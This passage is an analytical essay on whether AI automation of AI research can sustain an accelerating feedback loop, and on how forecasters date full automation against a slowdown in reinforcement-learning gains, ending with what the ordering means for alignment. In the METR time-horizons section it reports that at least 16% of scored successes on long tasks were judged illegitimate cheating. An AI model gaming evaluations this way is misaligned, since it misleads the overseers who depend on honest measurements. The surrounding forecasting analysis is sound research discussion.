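They also suggest estimating the effect from company spending. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, another dollar brings the same gain whichever input it buys, so the share spent on running AI shows how much the research depends on AI. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the same AI. At 35%, the loop would sustain itself only if running AI took up about half of all research spending. At 16%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

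No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. But it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Its median researcher's spending on agents, now $600 a day, was almost nothing in February, according to an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes.

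The return to research is also uncertain, because the threefold yearly gain in algorithms comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and estimates for the whole training process are higher. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate used, keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
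|---|---|---|
| 3 times (pretraining only) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process, lower estimate) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process, higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% a point would already be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return again. The estimates for the whole process also include gains from post-training, some of which came from reasoning RL while it was cheap to scale. If those gains flatten, the return could fall back towards 1, and a loop that seemed able to sustain itself would not be able to.

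A feedback loop too weak to compound still speeds up progress. At a little over half the required strength, it would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast, with each gain producing a smaller one, as under full automation.

### How an acceleration could fizzle out

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce growth spurts. If AI can improve only the process that accounts for half the cost of training, the total cost can fall by at most half, however efficient that process becomes. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

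AI could also become better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would favour software, mathematics and other work that a program can check. They add that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which would then spread the gains to other kinds of work.

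Many past algorithmic improvements have helped mainly in large training runs. If better algorithms added nothing until a company also had more training compute, research on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop producing better models. However, researchers may have found such algorithms because their compute was growing. With a fixed amount, people or AI might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

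Data could be the most important bottleneck once RL gains flatten. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, but developers are only beginning to learn how to build good RL problems. AI could help design these problems, which would directly extend the gains from RL if the problems were sound.

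METR's summary finds no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's evidence for a much weaker loop

Naam, a technology writer, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The lower end of his range matches the result above when labour has a third of the weight in research. He supports the estimate with OpenAI's records of how its researchers use agents.

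OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From this and the results on longer tasks, Naam calculates that the agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than on average since January. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. Extrapolating from ECI scores, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same success rate on METR tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as on OpenAI's own tasks.

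The gap is evidence that research is harder than benchmarks, but the 15 minutes understates what agents can do. Naam counts a task as a success only if nobody stepped in, and people sometimes step in to save time or because they changed their minds. When OpenAI includes tasks where people helped, it reports that success rates generally rose over the same months. Researchers probably also gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which could have kept the measured horizon flat. However, OpenAI excluded unclassified sessions, many of them probably open-ended research, and that tends to make the estimate too high.

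Naam's other main comparison, which he repeats in his follow-up, is between a 124-fold rise in OpenAI's token use per researcher and a 1.6-fold rise in the number of experiments each researcher ran. If that relationship held, each doubling of token use would increase the number of experiments by about 7%, and doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens.

That comparison understates what agents contribute. Spending on agents started from almost nothing, and a researcher who goes from one minute of agent time a day to two hours has increased it 120-fold, but nobody would expect 120 times the output. Agents also write code, watch training runs and analyse results, which may make each experiment more useful without increasing the number of experiments. On the other hand, some of the extra experiments probably came from having more chips, so the comparison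 gives agents too much credit for those. It mainly shows that research output does not grow in proportion to tokens.

In the follow-up, Naam asks whether companies could make up for weak agents by running huge numbers of them. He argues that larger teams solve many separate problems faster, but that adding agents soon stops helping with hard problems, because agents have to coordinate, copies of one model share blind spots, and some steps have to wait for earlier results. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in agents brings at best the same gain as the last, and often a smaller one. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

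The experiments cast doubt on that assumption, but they hold the model fixed, while in the loop the model improves and the number of copies grows. AI research also includes many separate problems, where Naam accepts that adding agents can help in proportion to their number. He calls the data limited and expects to revise his estimate as more data arrive.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the responses from both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam with evidence that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to excellent within a few years once they could be trained on problems with checkable answers. His comparison fits research that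 is easy to check better than research that needs expensive experiments.

### Friction inside the companies

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he attributes this to friction that grows as companies add more agents and compute.

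One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training comes from getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. Supervision is another source of friction, because a researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, some people can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Companies also have to decide who gets scarce chips, and Lambert does not expect them to give billions of dollars of compute to agents working alone.

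Supervision may be a temporary limit, because agents could learn to direct other agents, though Lambert expects agents in that role to run into the same problem. His argument about competing goals is stronger because it fits the results on open-ended research, where agents could do the engineering but judged their findings badly.

His forecast also depends on the scale used to measure progress. A steady tenfold gain in effective compute every year appears as a straight line on the ECI, so linear progress on that index can mean that algorithms are still improving exponentially. A steeper line would be evidence against his forecast. He still expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, because companies would be collecting the easy gains from a new tool, so a single fast year does not refute it.

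### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's safety policy contains a two-part test for this kind of acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

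Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In September, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, thezvi reports. In November, METR estimated it at about two times, which was higher than Anthropic's recent figure of 1.7 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae explains.

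Anthropic then changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a document on 9 November in which it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed progress.

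METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. If that is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks RL improves most. According to Infobae, METR warns that the measure may therefore exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Giving RL a larger share of the same total compute could also raise these scores. METR saw data on RL, but Anthropic's redactions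 prevent outsiders from judging how much RL contributed.

Anthropic's earlier denials were not strong evidence either. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February case for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up a lot before it is fully automated.

The doubling is consistent with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. A loop below the threshold can double the pace of progress once, as long as people and chips keep increasing. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising even if people and chips stopped increasing, and one year of data cannot show whether it would.

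### Two readings of steady progress

The public record is steadier than Anthropic's internal one. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue for one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. AI may be adding little to research, or it may be adding a lot while the other sources of progress weaken. The observed pace combines the two:

observed pace = pace that people would manage without AI × research speed-up

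If people alone would make progress at 95% of the old pace and AI makes research 1.05 times as fast, the observed pace stays the same. It also stays the same if people alone would make progress at only 60% of the old pace and AI makes research 1.67 times as fast.

Naam's evidence on experiments and short tasks favours the first case. But he also notes a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the company's pace, which favours the second. The rising cost of each unit of progress and the shrinking room to scale RL also favour the second. RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute at xAI by mid-2025 and was probably close at OpenAI by late 2026, so gains from scaling RL should have begun to slow. Larger pretraining runs, inference scaling and better methods from people could also have made up the difference, so steady progress in scores is, on its own,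 weak evidence that AI did.

Companies could test how much AI is contributing by randomly assigning research teams to older and newer models for a few months. The teams with older models should fall behind if AI is offsetting a slowdown, but do about as well as the others if it is adding little. A few months might be too short for research that takes longer to pay off, and a company in a race may not want to slow down half its teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

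Their list of data that companies could share also includes the growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024, how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. To check whether gains from RL itself are flattening, a company could run last year's training method, with last year's problems, at this year's scale. If the old method now gains little from extra compute while new models keep improving, research is making up for falling returns. The company could then use its record of who found the improvements to see how much of that research came from AI.

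Without such data, partial automation could hide the flattening for years. Agents that build RL problems, repair faulty tests or speed up training code all raise the gains from RL, so scores would keep climbing even as each increase in compute achieved less by itself. The extra spending would show up in research budgets, which companies mostly keep private.

How long this could last depends on how fast the speed-up grows. If the pace that people could manage alone fell by 20% a year, the speed-up would have to grow by 25% a year to compensate, nearly doubling in three years. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic gained almost that much in one year. But while people still do part of the work, their part limits the speed-up. Once the speed-up stopped growing, the observed pace would fall by the full 20% a year, and outsiders might think the flattening had just begun when it had started years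 earlier.

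## Forecasts that date both events, and the trend since

Forecasters outside the AI companies mostly must extrapolate from public trends. *METR Time Horizons*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does this to date both events. Its author thought companies could keep scaling up RL for "probably not much more than another year", until about early 2027. If time horizons nevertheless kept growing at their recent pace through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months. The author guessed that such models would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies. Progress would then accelerate further, and AI would pass broadly human-level ability in 2028 or 2029.

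### From five hours to six months

METR's data showed horizons doubling about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months on its original trend. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. The longest horizon METR had measured in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The time to a longer horizon is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

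Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 200 times as long as five hours. Growing from five hours to 1,000 takes 7.6 doublings, or just under 27 months at 3.5 months each. Counting from the end of November 2025, the horizon reaches six months in February 2028, as the post says.

The author's best guess was that this would not happen, and that the pace would start to slow in 2026 and return to 7-month doublings in 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. The table shows how the date changes if the slowdown happens all at once.

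| When 7-month doublings return | Horizon at that point | Six-month horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Never | | February 2028 |
| January 2027 | 66 hours | April 2029 |
| July 2026 | 20 hours | October 2029 |
| January 2026 | 6 hours | April 2030 |

If growth returns to the slower trend in January 2027, the six-month horizon arrives 14 months later than it would on the fast trend. Each doubling takes twice as long on the slower trend, so whatever the date of the return, the delay equals the time the fast trend would still have needed to reach that horizon.

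Uncertainty about the fast trend matters almost as much. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, gives 129 days after later corrections, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Without any slowdown, the six-month horizon arrives in August 2028 if the doubling time is 129 days, in February 2028 if it is 104 days, and in March 2029 if it is 158 days.

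Slower growth in compute could add to the delay. The post cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found that compute and horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. If horizons keep following compute after January 2027, and compute growth halves that month so that a doubling takes 14 months, AI reaches a six-month horizon in August 2031 instead of April 2029. If the same slowdown starts in January 2029, the date moves only to August 2029. The author expected compute growth to slow after 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

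The gains RL has already added would remain after a slowdown. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times longer than they would have been if they had doubled every 7 months, and companies achieved this without raising total compute faster than before. The author took this as a sign that AI progress depends less on compute than people had believed, because companies can find methods that need little compute at first and bring large gains.

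The post's link between horizons and research speed now looks doubtful. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled by October 2026, 16 months before the date the post gives, and that AI was the main cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best models could then complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Either AI can double the pace of research with a horizon far below six months, or METR's estimate is too high.

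### METR's measurements after February

METR also publishes horizons at an 80% success rate, and Metavert lists both kinds for recent models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
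| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months after Opus 4.5, it would reach about 12 hours in April 2026. If it doubled every 7 months, it would reach about 8 hours. Mythos Preview's measured horizon was longer than both, which favours the faster trend. But the low end of its interval is 8.5 hours, and the Opus 4.5 estimate is uncertain too, so the measurement can't rule out that growth had already begun to slow.

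METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes these figures, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to a model's success rates crosses 50%. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so when a model solves most of the tasks, the curve crosses 50% where there are hardly any tasks, and one or two results can move that point a long way. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. When METR reviewed runs that it had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

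In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra says that in January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She noted that METR had often estimated the human working time for long tasks instead of measuring it.

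Cotra also doubts that the measure means much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can split most month-long software projects into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might split much larger projects into tasks of that size, and horizons could jump without any single agent getting much better. She thinks this would work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months of work. Even so, the last few doublings before a six-month horizon could come faster than the first ones.

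The 80% horizons briefly seemed to show the expected slowdown. A commenter on the February post saw little growth after GPT-4, a rapid rise while companies scaled up RL, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Opus 4.6 fitted this pattern, since its 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2 but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. Mythos Preview didn't fit, because its 80% horizon was nearly four times that of Opus 4.5, and had grown proportionally slightly more than the 50% horizon. METR has many more tasks that take around three hours than tasks that take around 17, so the 80% figure is probably more reliable than the 50% figure, though it comes from a single model.

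Part of the earlier acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the same 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. In this analysis, difficulty barely rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and o1 (about 40 minutes). Because o1 was also the first model with reasoning RL, a simple trend line may make RL seem responsible for some growth that was easy for other reasons. Difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain the growth since o1.

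### Epoch AI's index and newer readings

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted new results best. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not focused their RL on such conditions, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

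The best ECI score has since risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, up to September 2026. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the index implies a doubling about every four months. A return to 7-month doublings would reduce its growth to less than 9 points a year. The slowdown predicted in the February post to begin in 2026 was therefore not visible in public models by September. The post dated the full slowdown to 2027, so its forecast could still prove right.

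METR found that Anthropic's score on its internal version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public scores came from catching up with the leaders, which would help to explain why the best public score kept rising at its old pace.

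METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks than those in the old set, and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore continues mainly on tasks that RL can train directly.

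Naam's figures for real work are much lower than the benchmark trend. At an 80% success rate, he finds task lengths of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If task lengths double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by about 20 months without slowing it. But Naam finds the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Harder assignments could again explain part of this.

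### What a steady trend can hide

Benchmark scores combine the gains from pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and better data, so they can keep rising after one of these sources weakens. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of RL and inference scaling even for the original acceleration, because companies introduced both within a few months of each other.

In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AI progress had been unusually fast in 2025, partly because of easy gains from RL and partly because of rising costs relative to human labour. He expected both factors to matter less in 2026 but still predicted faster progress than in 2025, partly because companies were about to scale up training compute, probably mostly for pretraining. If he was right, the ECI could have stayed on trend while the gains from RL shrank.

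A test of GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does when it must answer without writing out its reasoning, and so can't benefit from long computation. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. The result suggests that the underlying model improved a great deal, which better pretraining would explain. RL could also have contributed, because it changes the model's answers even when the model writes no reasoning.

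METR is the only outside organisation that has used a leading company's internal data to look for limits on progress. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and is not confident in this conclusion. It also did not assess RL separately from overall progress.

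### Forecasts for automation

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later, then earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the developers now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one.

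Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an automated coder requires growth to accelerate, even from his faster rate of one doubling every four months. Getting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to one year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes 10.7 doublings, which at that rate would take until September 2029.

The project's other check compares reality with its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the scenario's year-long progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 the figure was closer to 75%, which by the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to push these dates back.

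In November, METR's study of Anthropic led the group to change its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They infer from the study that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They used several methods to estimate dates from this and other evidence.

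| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July to December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures model and keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

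The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The earliest date comes from a model that had largely failed to predict the speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance, so matching it means discarding nearly all of the simulations. The forecasters could not establish why the model had been wrong. The date is later if the simulations must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. METR's range for Anthropic's total speed-up starts at 1.3, and if AI accounts for 80% of that increase, its contribution is about 1.2, not 1.7.

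The straight-line methods assume that whatever drove the past year's progress will continue through 2027. If part of that progress came from RL compute growing faster than total compute, and that faster growth ends around the start of 2027, their dates are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

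Greenblatt made his forecasts in April, before METR's study. He gives a 30% chance of what he calls AI R&D parity by the end of 2028, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gives a 26% chance of full automation, where firing them would slow research by only about 5%. His median for parity is early 2031. He expects growth in compute to start slowing within about three years, because of limits on chip production or investment. He had thought in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough that broke the existing trends. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate, if correct, is a reason to make his dates earlier.

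In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, though he did not expect it in 2026. He argues that AI advances mostly when people scale up a system, find what breaks and fix it, and that radical new ideas are rare. In one example, Anthropic asked its models to speed up a small training program. Their average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Like most of his examples, this test has an easily checked score, so his evidence is strongest for engineering.

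METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. This meant a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that post-training was the part of AI progress most likely to accelerate and that chip growth was unlikely to accelerate. The groups were very small, and they answered long before METR's findings at Anthropic.

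### Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa's forecast, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), does not use time horizons at all. He wanted an alternative to the AI Futures model, which has 33 parameters. By changing only the one that determines whether doublings get faster, he could move its automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters. In it, research output depends on human labour L, compute C and the share f of research tasks that AI can do:

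research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour available for each of the rest. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. Research output improves the efficiency of software, S, though each improvement is harder than the last. Better software and more compute then increase the share of tasks that AI can do:

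ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S ÷ E)

Here E is the amount of effective compute, C × S, at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. As f approaches 100%, each additional percentage point takes more effective compute, and f never reaches 100%.

Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the simulations, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The median simulation passes 99% automation in the second half of 2032 or slightly earlier.

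A rough calculation shows how much RL could matter in this model. Suppose AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026, and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range. Reaching 99% then takes about 3.5 million times as much effective compute. If software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If compute only doubles each year from 2029, that falls to tenfold, and AI reaches 99% in March 2032. Now suppose the gains from RL flatten at the start of 2027, and software growth falls to threefold a year, the older estimate for pretraining alone. AI then reaches 99% in September 2033, 18 months later. The calculation leaves out both AI's help with research and the growing difficulty of improvements.

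Kwa's results depend most on how quickly improvements get harder and how quickly better models increase automation. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it stalls because growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find nothing new worth scaling. He notes that companies have already moved from pretraining to several forms of RL and to inference, and that one or two more such methods could keep progress going.

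### Where the forecasts differ

The last column shows the order each forecast implies. "RL slowdown" means the point at which RL compute can no longer grow faster than the total.

| Forecaster | Milestone and date | Assumption about RL or compute | Order implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *METR Time Horizons*, February 2026 | Research about twice as fast in early 2028, if the pace holds | RL scaling lasts little more than a year | RL slowdown first |
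| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Lifland: mid-2030) | Horizons now double every 4 to 4.5 months | Not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown, RL not separate | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, April 2026 | 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, median for parity early 2031 | Compute growth slows within about three years | Compute slowdown before his median |
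| Kwa, for METR, February 2026 | Over 99% automation in 2032 | Compute growth slows after 2029, RL not separate | Compute slowdown first, RL not stated |
| Cotra, for Planned Obsolescence, February 2026 | 10% chance of full automation in 2026, more likely within three to five years | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clark, 2026 | At least 60% chance of AI building its successor by the end of 2028 | Scaling trends continue | Not stated |
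| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision in March 2028 | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | 20% (specialists) or 8% (superforecasters) chance of progress three times as fast before 2029 | Growth in chips unlikely to accelerate | Not stated |

Some of the differences come only from the choice of milestone. But Greenblatt uses a milestone similar to that of Lifland and colleagues, and their dates are still more than three years apart.

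Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 when it lowered this number, and earlier in November 2026 when it raised the number because of METR's estimate. A larger speed-up today also makes later improvements arrive sooner, so a small change in it moves the date a lot. METR's estimate is therefore unusually important, although it is uncertain and covers only one company.

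Forecasters also disagree about whether benchmark results carry over to research. The November forecasts and Clark's essay rely heavily on tests with checkable answers, where progress has stayed on trend or accelerated. Naam points to the short tasks that agents complete reliably at OpenAI and Google. If he is right that the gap between benchmark results and research is widening, a longer METR horizon will bring less automation than the forecasts assume.

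Assumptions about RL explain less of the disagreement, because almost none of these forecasters model it separately. A flattening at the start of 2027 would delay the February post's milestone by 14 months and Kwa's by about 18. Either delay could move a forecast from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, but both are small compared with the 21-year gap between the two settings of the AI Futures model.

If RL compute stops growing faster than total compute around the end of 2026 or in early 2027, it will do so before full automation in nearly all these forecasts. The February 2027 result puts the two events closest together. But none of the forecasts dates the point at which each tenfold increase in RL compute starts to bring much smaller gains, so they leave open whether AI research could be automated before then.

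## Which order is better for alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and to give people ways to check that they do. If the gains from reinforcement learning slow down before AI research is fully automated, as most of the forecasts imply, alignment researchers will probably have a period of slower AI progress before the most dangerous systems arrive. If automation comes first, they will have much more help from AI but much less time to use it.

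Which order is better depends on whether alignment research finishes before AI systems become capable enough to do catastrophic harm if they are misaligned. For example, if that level of capability were four years away at today's pace and the alignment work needed to handle it would take six years, the work would finish two years too late.

| | Dangerous capability arrives | Alignment work finishes |
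|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 years | 6 years |
| Flattening halves the pace of capability | 8 years | 6 years |
| Automation speeds up both fourfold | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Automation speeds up capability fourfold, alignment twofold | 1 year | 3 years |
| Automation speeds up capability fourfold, alignment eightfold | 1 year | 9 months |

For alignment research to finish in time here, automation has to speed it up at least 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capability progress. If the gains from reinforcement learning flatten first, that only has to slow capability progress by a third, provided that alignment research doesn't slow too.

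### More time after a flattening

The published argument for more time is an argument for slowing down deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have revealed little about the risks. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes using the time for more careful operations, alignment with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing.

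The same argument should apply if the gains from RL slow down on their own. But a company that chooses to slow down can move people to safety work, while a company that runs out of gains from RL will want its best researchers to find the next method.

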